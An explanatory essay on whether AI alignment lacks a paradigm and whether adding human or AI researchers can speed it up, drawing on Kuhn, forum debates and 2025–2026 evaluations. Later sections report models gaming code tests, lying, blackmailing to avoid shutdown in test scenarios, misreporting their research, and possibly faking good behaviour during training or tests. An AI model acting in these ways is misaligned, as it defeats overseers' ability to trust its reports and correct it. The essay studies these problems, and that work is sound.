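# Is AI alignment a preparadigmatic field that more labor cannot advance?

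## What "preparadigmatic" means and how alignment researchers came to use it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The term also refers to the field that studies this problem. Researchers work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and some work independently on grants. Many of them debate the field's direction on the forum LessWrong and its technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

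Empirical alignment researchers train, test and inspect existing models. Some work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical weights, but nobody writes down what the finished weights compute, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that detects cars from wheels low in its field of view and windows above them. Agent foundations researchers do more theoretical work on what agents, goals and abstractions are. They want results that hold for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design.

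People on LessWrong have long disagreed about whether having more people do alignment research would help. Some researchers there call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacks shared concepts, and infer that adding people who do ordinary incremental work will not solve alignment. Empirical researchers reply that experiments on existing models make progress and can produce the shared concepts.

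### Kuhn's account

The vocabulary comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In its second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn defines a paradigm as a scientific achievement unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to work on. A paradigm gives the field its concepts, methods, problems and standards of success.

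Before a field has its first paradigm, it has only competing schools. Every fact that might bear on the subject looks about equally relevant, so people collect whichever facts are easiest to find. Then one school produces something striking enough to attract most of the next generation, the other schools fade, and normal science begins. Normal science is Kuhn's term for research within an accepted paradigm, in which scientists measure the paradigm's constants more exactly, extend it to new cases, and bring its predictions closer to observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares this work to solving a crossword, because the solver expects that a solution exists and that familiar methods will reach it. Scientists ignore or explain away anomalies, the results that don't fit the paradigm, for as long as they can. But if enough troublesome anomalies accumulate,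 scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A scientific revolution occurs if a rival paradigm replaces the old one, and normal science then resumes.

Kuhn's main example of the early stage is optics before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. One group thought light was particles coming off objects. Another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third combined the medium with something the eye itself sent out. Each school stressed the phenomena its own theory explained best and made ad hoc adjustments to account for the rest. Since no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, each rebuilt the field from its foundations, chose supporting experiments fairly freely, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Newton's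 *Opticks* ended this disagreement, and for most of the eighteenth century physicists agreed that light consisted of particles. They could then work on narrower questions, such as whether those particles exert pressure on what they hit.

Kuhn credits all the earlier schools with significant contributions to the concepts, phenomena and techniques from which Newton drew the paradigm. He insists that their members were scientists, though their work added up to "something less than science".

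After the philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn had used "paradigm" in many different ways, he distinguished two senses in a postscript to the second edition of 1970. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a particular solved problem that later researchers imitate. In the broad sense, it is the whole set of theories, values, instruments and assumptions that a community shares. Alignment researchers mostly mean the broad sense, which matters for the disagreement over what the field should do next.

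### How the word reached alignment

An early use came from Olah and colleagues, who did experiments. They wrote that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm felt "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. The comparison came from their conversations with Tom McGrath of DeepMind. They called for more experiments, and proposed studying a neural network somewhat as a biologist studies an organism and making small claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit (a small connected piece of the network) should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

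In 2021, Adam Shimi, a researcher who wrote on the Alignment Forum, contrasted alignment with complexity theory, a mature branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute. A reader with basic training in complexity theory can place a paper without knowing who wrote it, because the result will be one of a few familiar types, such as a lower bound or a new algorithm. In alignment, a reader places a new post by looking at the author's name and guessing the school of thought.

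Shimi proposed splitting the goal "make AIs well-behaved" into parts rather than hurrying to adopt one paradigm. A paradigm for some underlying abstraction, such as agency, might take decades or centuries to become useful for alignment, which is too slow if powerful AI arrives soon. A paradigm that fixed the statement of the problem would come too early, because nobody yet knows the right statement. Under Shimi's proposal, some researchers would work out what sort of AI people will build, others would work out what "well-behaved" should mean, and others would look for solutions under stated assumptions about both. Each part could hold several paradigms at once, and work on solutions could go on before anyone had settled the definitions. A commenter objected that this structure was itself an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed.

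John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in a 2021 guide for newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. Wentworth claims that "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems", where a frame is the set of concepts, tools and questions a researcher uses to approach a problem. Wentworth makes finding the right frames a central part of the job, quotes Kuhn's passage on optics, and warns newcomers that they too will spend a lot of effort explaining their frames and strategy to people who do not share them. This effort helps the field, since ideas must spread before a paradigm can form, and it helps independent researchers get funding and useful comments. In *The Plan*, also from 2021, Wentworth's own first step is to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency", and the second is to build an AI that learns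 human values.

The word then became a standard description of the field. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for outsiders, opens by defining it. *Disagreements about Alignment* reports that the word is common and takes it to imply that the core disagreements will eventually be resolved. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from an agent foundations group, adds that although there is no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, there is a generally agreed cluster of phenomena and problems that needs one.

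### The argument and its two versions

None of this yet amounts to a case against adding people. That case takes further premises, which different researchers have supplied:

1. Alignment has no paradigm. Its researchers do not share concepts, methods and standards of success.
2. In a field without a paradigm, ordinary incremental work does not add up to a solution.
3. The field needs new frames, and extra people do not find them much faster, because the search takes rare insight or because its steps must follow one another.
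4. Experiments on existing models will not supply the frames, because those models do not yet show the difficulties that will matter most in more capable ones.
5. Therefore, adding researchers who do ordinary incremental work will not solve alignment.

Kuhn is mainly relevant to the claims that alignment lacks a paradigm and that ordinary work fails to add up without one. His chapters contain no theory of how the number of researchers affects the pace of discovery. Kuhn thought that facts gathered with little guidance from theory are only very occasionally clear enough to yield a first paradigm. But the electrical experimenters of the eighteenth century, who also had no common paradigm, did have real theories, and Kuhn says those theories partly determined which problems they took up. Alignment researchers who experiment with a hypothesis in mind look more like them than like people who collect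 miscellaneous facts.

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that ordinary labor achieves nothing and only deep insight helps. The weak version is that ordinary labor achieves something but is not the bottleneck, so doubling it would bring a solution only slightly closer.

Kuhn's text does not support the strong version. Daniel Tan's *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) comes close to it, attributing to Kuhn the view that all research in a field without a paradigm is fact-gathering, mostly at random. Kuhn wrote that early fact-gathering is much closer to random than later work, but that it was essential to the origin of many significant sciences, even though it produces a "morass". The weak version has more support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, competing schools have little opportunity for collective progress, and even progress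 within one school is hard because its members spend so much energy arguing over fundamentals. An additional researcher probably contributes less in such a field than in one where those arguments have ended.

The researchers associated with the slogan made a milder claim than the strong version. Wentworth wrote the guide to recruit more people, provided that they bring frames the field lacks, and recommends that newcomers draw on economics, systems biology or whatever else they know that others in the field don't. Wentworth declines to argue about whether minor contributions matter too, because readers of such a guide are probably not aiming for them. This is at most the weak version, and it concerns the kind of labor more than the amount. Shimi held neither version. A field where people work on definitions and solutions at the same time has a use for ordinary research within each set of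 assumptions.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for agent foundations, is the most pessimistic of the three. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares no longer considers it feasible to finish alignment before AI becomes dangerously capable, unless civilization achieves uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumphs. Soares thinks interpretability research will probably help developers improve their designs before it reveals that an AI has the wrong aims. This claim is about the order of results, so someone could accept it and still think that a thousand more interpretability researchers would learn a great deal. Soares's separate argument about serial work, meaning research that extra people cannot shorten, bears more directly on whether adding researchers would help.

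### How a first paradigm wins

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher on the forum, thinks that Wentworth drew the wrong advice from Kuhn. In Kwa's view, a paradigm emerges when one school solves a problem that the others already considered important, rather than when schools explain their frames to one another until everyone settles on an average. The solution persuades the other schools that something in the successful school's frame is right. Kwa relies on Kuhn's statement, near the start of his third chapter, that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. He therefore thinks alignment researchers should find out which problems the different camps take seriously, from Soares to people who run experiments at AI companies, and attack those problems with their own frames.

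This seems right as a reading of Kuhn. For him, the concrete achievement comes first, and people later abstract concepts, laws and points of view from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mature science as emerging in the same order. One school solves problems that all the schools share in a particularly impressive way, its success draws adherents from the others, and agreement on theory and method comes along with agreement on the solution. Wentworth's definition of a paradigm as a set of shared frames captures the broad sense of the word but leaves out the exemplar, the concrete achievement that Kuhn thinks unifies the rest.

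The correction weakens the argument against more labor but does not refute it. If paradigms come from solved problems, then people who work on solving problems are at least doing the right kind of work, and a larger field makes more attempts. But a solution has to impress outsiders, and a routine improvement on one school's preferred measure usually won't. Kwa also grants that a researcher must first develop a frame until it can solve something.

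The camps in alignment may also disagree about which problems are acute. Kuhn thought that supporters of competing paradigms may disagree about which problems a candidate paradigm should solve, and the optical schools each had their own favorite phenomena. Dovetail reports rough agreement on a cluster of problems, but that agreement may be too loose for researchers to judge whether a given experiment has solved one of them. Where it is too loose, explaining frames can help them find out what would count as success, and Wentworth's advice regains some of its force.

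Philosophers have questioned Kuhn's scheme itself. Karl Popper called the normal scientist a badly taught victim of indoctrination and considered normal science a danger. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, answers that Kuhn never described normal science as dogmatic, and that scientists keep to a paradigm because it has succeeded and nothing better is available. This also counts against any plan to make alignment paradigmatic by agreement, since commitment without such successes would be unjustified. Stephen Toulmin's objection weakens the forum's argument more. He held that revisions of basic ideas are far more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed, and that they happen within normal science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kuhn could reply that such revisions do not change the paradigm, but this requires a clear line between what belongs to the paradigm and what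 does not, which Kuhn arguably never drew. If ordinary work can revise a field's basic ideas, incremental researchers might also find new frames.

Shimi later raised a related doubt, faulting Popper, Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend for looking for a few simple rules that would fit every science. Physicists often do well to guess that an unknown function is simple, but the same habit would work badly for social processes or advanced machine learning. Kuhn took his sequence of stages largely from physics and chemistry, and it may not fit a field whose purpose is to make a technology behave as intended. Kuhn says that a field's specialist journals and societies arrive with its first paradigm, but he exempts medicine, technology and law, which serve an external social need.

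Whether the field lacks a paradigm depends on where one draws its borders. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience. This includes the idea that networks represent things across many neurons at once, and the practice of disabling a part to see what stops working. Sharkey does not think this paradigm is a good one, and says the field's current approach had entered a crisis by 2025, with no satisfactory definition even of a "feature", its basic unit. Sharkey also grants that the judgment is partly subjective, and that someone who classes interpretability under machine learning could validly call it preparadigmatic.

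## Why adding researchers might not shorten the work

In 2022 Soares gave a well-known reason to doubt that a larger field would be faster at finding whatever new frames alignment needs. His toy model divides research into parallelizable work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, whose steps must be done in order.

### Serial time

Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. In Soares's model, 900 of these come in chunks that one person can finish in five years without waiting for anyone else. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on those chunks at the same time, but each chunk still takes at least 25 years.

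Hiring shortens the work at first. Ten people need 100 years to finish everything, and twenty need 50. Forty need 25, because four of them can take the long chunks while the other 36 do the remaining 900 person-years of work. Hiring more than forty people doesn't bring the finishing date any closer. Four thousand people would complete the parallel work in five years and then wait another twenty for the long chunks.

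If dangerously capable AI is 26 years away, the field finishes with a year to spare. If it comes two years sooner, the field has only 24 years for serial work that takes 25, and it fails even if it has done all 900 person-years of parallel work. This was Soares's main point, and he made it in reply to researchers who admitted that their work sped up AI development but defended it because it advanced alignment more. He was arguing more against losing time than against hiring. Soares thinks alignment needs a lot of both serial and parallel labor, and that serial labor is the bottleneck.

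Soares made up the figures, so the argument depends on whether alignment contains anything like 25 years of serial work. As a rule of thumb, Soares suggests that observing how current systems behave parallelizes well, while work that requires the right concepts is more serial. One reason is that, in his reading of history, fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until newcomers arrive who are skilled enough to grasp the problem and young enough to find another angle. If alignment needs three rounds of this, hiring more researchers will not fit them into five years.

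One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering parallelizes well, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Another answered that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers can help implement it once somebody does. This answer presupposes that the field lacks a paradigm, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on both theory and experiments, said in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he doubted safety research is less parallelizable.

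A further objection seems stronger to me than the wartime one, so to speak, because it grants the model.

Anyone who wants to prioritize serial work must know which work is serial, and they may learn that from the results of parallel work.

### Stacking

In 2023 Soares added that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that their efforts do not add up so that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that each new person with a promising intuition sets off in a new direction. Wentworth's arrival did not speed up Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, and Shimi's arrival did not speed up any of those three. Good support staff and a like-minded colleague might double one leader's pace, but Soares had tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue a single direction, and all of them failed. Soares explains that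 there are very many possible approaches and few people have any useful intuition about them, so two such people rarely start in the same place.

In Soares's toy model, every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one. Soares grants that real paths differ in length, so extra people shorten the expected wait at least a little.

How much they shorten it depends on how the lengths vary. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each path takes at least 10 years plus a random extra time, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. (This means that after the first 10 years, the chance of success in the next year stays the same however long the search has lasted.) If *n* independent paths run at once, the first success comes *n* times as quickly after the minimum, so:

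expected time to the first success = 10 + 20/*n* years

On average, success takes 30 years with one path, 15 with four and 11 with twenty. The gains look larger near a deadline. If dangerous AI arrives in 12 years, one path has about a 10% chance of succeeding in time, and twenty have about an 86% chance. If it arrives in nine years, no number of paths is enough.

Without the 10-year minimum, one researcher would take 20 years on average, and four on separate paths would take 5, a quarter of the time. So research effort can stack even when researchers don't help each other. The stacking argument works only if every path has a long minimum time, which makes it the same as the serial-time argument.

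Several people on the forum replied to Soares that the field should spread out for this reason. One added that pursuing many directions in parallel is especially valuable when results are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few directions are worth far more than the rest. In that commenter's simulation, the value of the best direction grew roughly in proportion to the number of directions tried. It would grow much more slowly if results followed a bell curve. The commenter accepted that if each direction takes some minimum time, that would still delay everyone.

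Another reply disputed the observation itself. Several groups were already working on interpretability, and several on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. Soares listed people known for having their own programs, so little overlap was likely. A direction that someone pursues for years without anyone joining may also be unproductive. Soares is less convinced that the shared programs are valuable, so this part of the dispute is about which research matters.

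### Speed, copies and checking

AI labor can make research faster or add more researchers. If a problem takes 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, a researcher who works ten times as fast as a human finishes in 2.5 years, but ten copies working at human speed still need 25.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a similar point about research in general. Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell instead caps useful effort at whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. For example, some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier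 ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with plans that don't duplicate each other.

Copies of an AI researcher have an advantage over human researchers in coordination, because each new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, without years of education. But the copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. In the worked example, *n* is the number of independent paths, so a thousand copies that all favor one approach could amount to a single path and leave the expected wait at 30 years. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

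Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike's goal is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. People would need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can read and understand the work of a human-level researcher, and if humans could have solved the full problem, such a model could too. Leike expects to get there through incremental improvements, encouraged by how much better behaved Anthropic's models became during 2025.

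The plan works best where researchers can measure progress. Leike's examples include weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model and researchers measure how much of the performance gap between them the training closes. Choosing research because it is measurable risks what Wentworth calls streetlighting. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear measure of success. Automated alignment research is one of these tasks. Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the findings, though filtering requires someone who can recognize a good finding.

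Leike also notes that decisions about taste take up only a small fraction of alignment researchers' time. The size of that fraction matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the whole. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply it to AI progress in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Automating everything except taste could make a project up to twenty times faster if taste takes 5% of the time, but at most twice as fast if it takes half. Soares's long chunks consist mostly of conceptual work, so in his model taste takes a large share of the time.

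The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why conceptual work is the hard part of alignment research to hand over to AI. People can check empirical research much as they check biology or physics, with further experiments and predictions, and they can check mathematics formally. But they can only think and argue about questions such as what agency is, or whether an approach that nobody can test yet is any good. In fields like philosophy, this leaves a lot of lasting disagreement. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI should meet. Wentworth shares the worry about checking, which matters more to someone who thinks the field lacks concepts.

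Carlsmith nonetheless supports the plan. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that can't be checked. Automated empirical researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, which would help people trust AI with conceptual work later. If Carlsmith is right, ordinary labor comes first and helps produce the conceptual insight.

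### Tests of AI researchers

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which is close to what Kuhn called normal science. Tests published since July support this claim most strongly for problems with a clear score.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended machine-learning problems. Alignment researchers also study one kind, making a model resist adversarial prompts. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same score in less than half the computing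 time. For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This bears on Soares's model because the experiments ran one after another. Opus 5.5 saved serial time by choosing better experiments, and extra researchers could not have saved that time simply by running more experiments at once. But solutions to the problems could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

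They also had an AI model classify 540 of the AI submissions by novelty. None of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the human submissions, 72% combined published methods largely unchanged. The test therefore rewarded skilled ordinary research, and it doesn't show whether AI can produce a new idea when a problem requires one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested invention more directly. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently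 by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups of the results were misleading. Two newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it, so carrying out the idea was also hard.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but abandoned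 them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. The model, Opus 4.8, was also not the strongest now available. On TasteVal, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, well below Opus 5.5. But newer models also struggled in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists supplied the research directions and the conditions for success. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, passing on 11 of its 15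 papers.

Agents do better on alignment problems with a fixed score than at judging which alignment research is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which parallel agents outperformed a limited human comparison on weak-to-strong training. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%, even after they had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. This makes even the human standard fairly loose, as one would expect in a field without a paradigm.

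### A new construction in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can supply more than incremental work comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the proof checker Lean confirmed. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the notoriously difficult problems called NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, comments in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by looking at only a few places. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

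This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine familiar methods, and it weakens the claim that insight must wait for a rare person with the right intuition. But the new code was a way to answer a question that the computer scientist Subhash Khot had already stated exactly, and Lean could check the answer without anyone judging whether the construction was illuminating. Anyone proposing a frame for alignment would have to settle what the question is, and no proof checker can confirm that a definition of "agency" or "human values" captures what people care about.

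A frame also has to be usable by other researchers. Kuhn's exemplars unify a field because later researchers imitate them, which requires understanding them. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by any human, and Moshkovitz found this one impossible to read without AI help. If alignment researchers could state part of their problem as a theorem, AI might shorten one of Soares's 25-year chunks to the time it takes people to find the right statement and understand the proof.

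## Whether experiments on current models can build a paradigm

Engineers usually make a technology work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. Wentworth calls this the iterative design loop. If it works for alignment, experiments on existing models could gradually produce safer systems and the shared concepts the field lacks, and more researchers could run more experiments. But in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that the loop will probably fail where it matters most.

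### How trial and error could fail

Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if they can see an AI's problems and fix them iteratively. If AI does kill everyone, the likely reason is that this process failed, so Wentworth concludes that researchers should focus on situations where it fails. Two such situations were already well known in 2022. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first very capable system has to be right on the first try, or a model might behave well only to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth adds several others that require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive model.

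Training can hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same flaw. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This removes the faults that raters notice and favors the ones they overlook, even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

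People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a power source would not prompt them to ask. An AI could suggest better questions, but people need background knowledge to judge the suggestions. If one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode, and another says that it lets people see distant places, the lord has no easy and safe way to find out who is right. Other harms appear too slowly for testing. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and its damage became visible only after decades of widespread use.

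Finally, what people measure can drift away from what they want. Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of a voter named Bob. Trial and error can find a way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't find a way to help him work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. In most fields people have a fairly good idea of what they want, but Wentworth says that working this out is a central part of the alignment problem. The argument depends on the missing paradigm here, because researchers without an agreed standard of success can't be sure that a better score is an improvement.

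One commenter called the choice between "the loop works" and "the loop fails" a false dichotomy. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so the commenter argued that the question is whether the loop works well enough. Wentworth answered that if iteration is enough, companies will do it anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. Extra work by alignment researchers would matter only if the companies' own iteration fell slightly short, which he considers very unlikely. The commenter replied that even if such close cases are only 5% of the possibilities, researchers may do the most good by aiming at them.

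Christiano is less pessimistic than Wentworth. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He thinks the trouble is that nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they build a very capable AI. That makes the institutional problem much harder, but has less effect on the scientific one.

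A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), gives rough odds. Its author imagines a very cautious team that starts with an AI about as capable as a large group of brilliant people. The AI mostly accepts correction and shutdown, but imperfectly. The author puts the chance that a jump in capabilities ruins the project at 25%, the chance that deception or hidden problems do at 50%, and the chance that confusion about the goal does at 70%. If these are independent:

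chance of success = 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

The author and Wentworth both expect the project to fail, but only Wentworth is sure of it. Confusion about the goal is the largest of the three risks and the one that better concepts would reduce most directly.

In the comments, Wentworth objected that training on a model's outputs puts no direct pressure on the reasoning behind them. Such training can reward a model for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for schemes, which may be easier than actually searching. More generally, he thinks people who measure something easy as evidence about something hard are usually not measuring what they think they are.

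### Streetlighting

By the end of 2024, Wentworth's hope that alignment would become paradigmatic was "basically dead". In his postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that paradigms had begun to form, but mostly around problems that are easy rather than important. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

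Wentworth illustrates the cause with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy-related work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. As this pattern repeats across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, because funders can see output more easily than its effect on humanity's survival.

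A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without accurate feedback, sees no way to begin, and flinches back to an easier problem. She then justifies the switch, for example by calling the easier problem a useful step. Wentworth doesn't think arguing with Carol would help, because she would find another justification. He wants to recruit people who can see a way into the hard problems, which in his experience takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. A doctorate isn't necessary, and Wentworth doesn't have one. He blames the shortage of such people on the field's reliance on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, because the clubs mostly supply typical science and engineering undergraduates.

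This comes closer than Wentworth's 2021 guide to saying that ordinary labor is useless. But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, or working on what is easy rather than what matters, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also grants that his selection story would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. The story explains how a field could end up working on the wrong problems, but it isn't evidence that alignment has.

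A commenter disputed the example, arguing that Alice may have given up at the first obstacle, since no theorem rules out useful versions of debate or of eliciting latent knowledge. Problems that are intractable in the worst case often have solvable special cases, and experiments had already found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The commenter added that new directions often emerge while researchers iterate on old ones, and that the field's best new frames have mostly come from other disciplines rather than from exceptional talent. Wentworth's own guide had recommended drawing on other disciplines, but that is a reason to recruit from many fields rather than only from physics.

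In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one reviewer scored the postmortem −4, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice to prioritize tractable problems. The same reviewer cited a comment by Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably, while a few people still do good work. If so, a field with a lot of poor work may still be advancing, but new recruits won't necessarily do good work. Another reviewer gave the postmortem +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

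### Results from current models

Anthropic's 2025 models are the best evidence that the loop can work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that several models from early in the year behaved badly after heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often gamed the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In test scenarios, most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

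Anthropic's main measure of such behavior is automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to make the target misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. To reduce agentic misalignment, the category that includes blackmail, Anthropic added some example data, training prompts and artificial data for its reward model. The rate of this misbehavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and remained there when Leike wrote in January 2026.

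The models may have only learned to recognize tests and behave well during them. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this inside Opus 4.5 and found a training dataset that made it much more aware of being evaluated. After they removed the dataset, the model became less aware and less misaligned. If its good behavior had depended on spotting tests, removing the dataset should have made it behave worse. Leike concludes that this awareness played a fairly small part in the improvement, but he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

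Leike also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, improving a model would feel like trying to raise a score on a test nobody can inspect or fully trust. The lack of progress on fuzzy tasks is an early warning. Anthropic worked on them for a good part of 2025 and doesn't know why its methods failed. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has reliable answers for don't benefit from extra reasoning.

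Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, makes the more worried case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned but that researchers have not yet faced the main problems that could make alignment hard. They have not had to oversee a system whose work they cannot understand. They have seen models behave well for the wrong reasons, but these cases were easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad reasoning and researchers could provoke the behavior with invented scenarios.

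Hubinger worries most about extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering resources and power, and could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to fake good behavior so that training did not change its goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. By late 2025 developers had not done enough of this training to test the idea.

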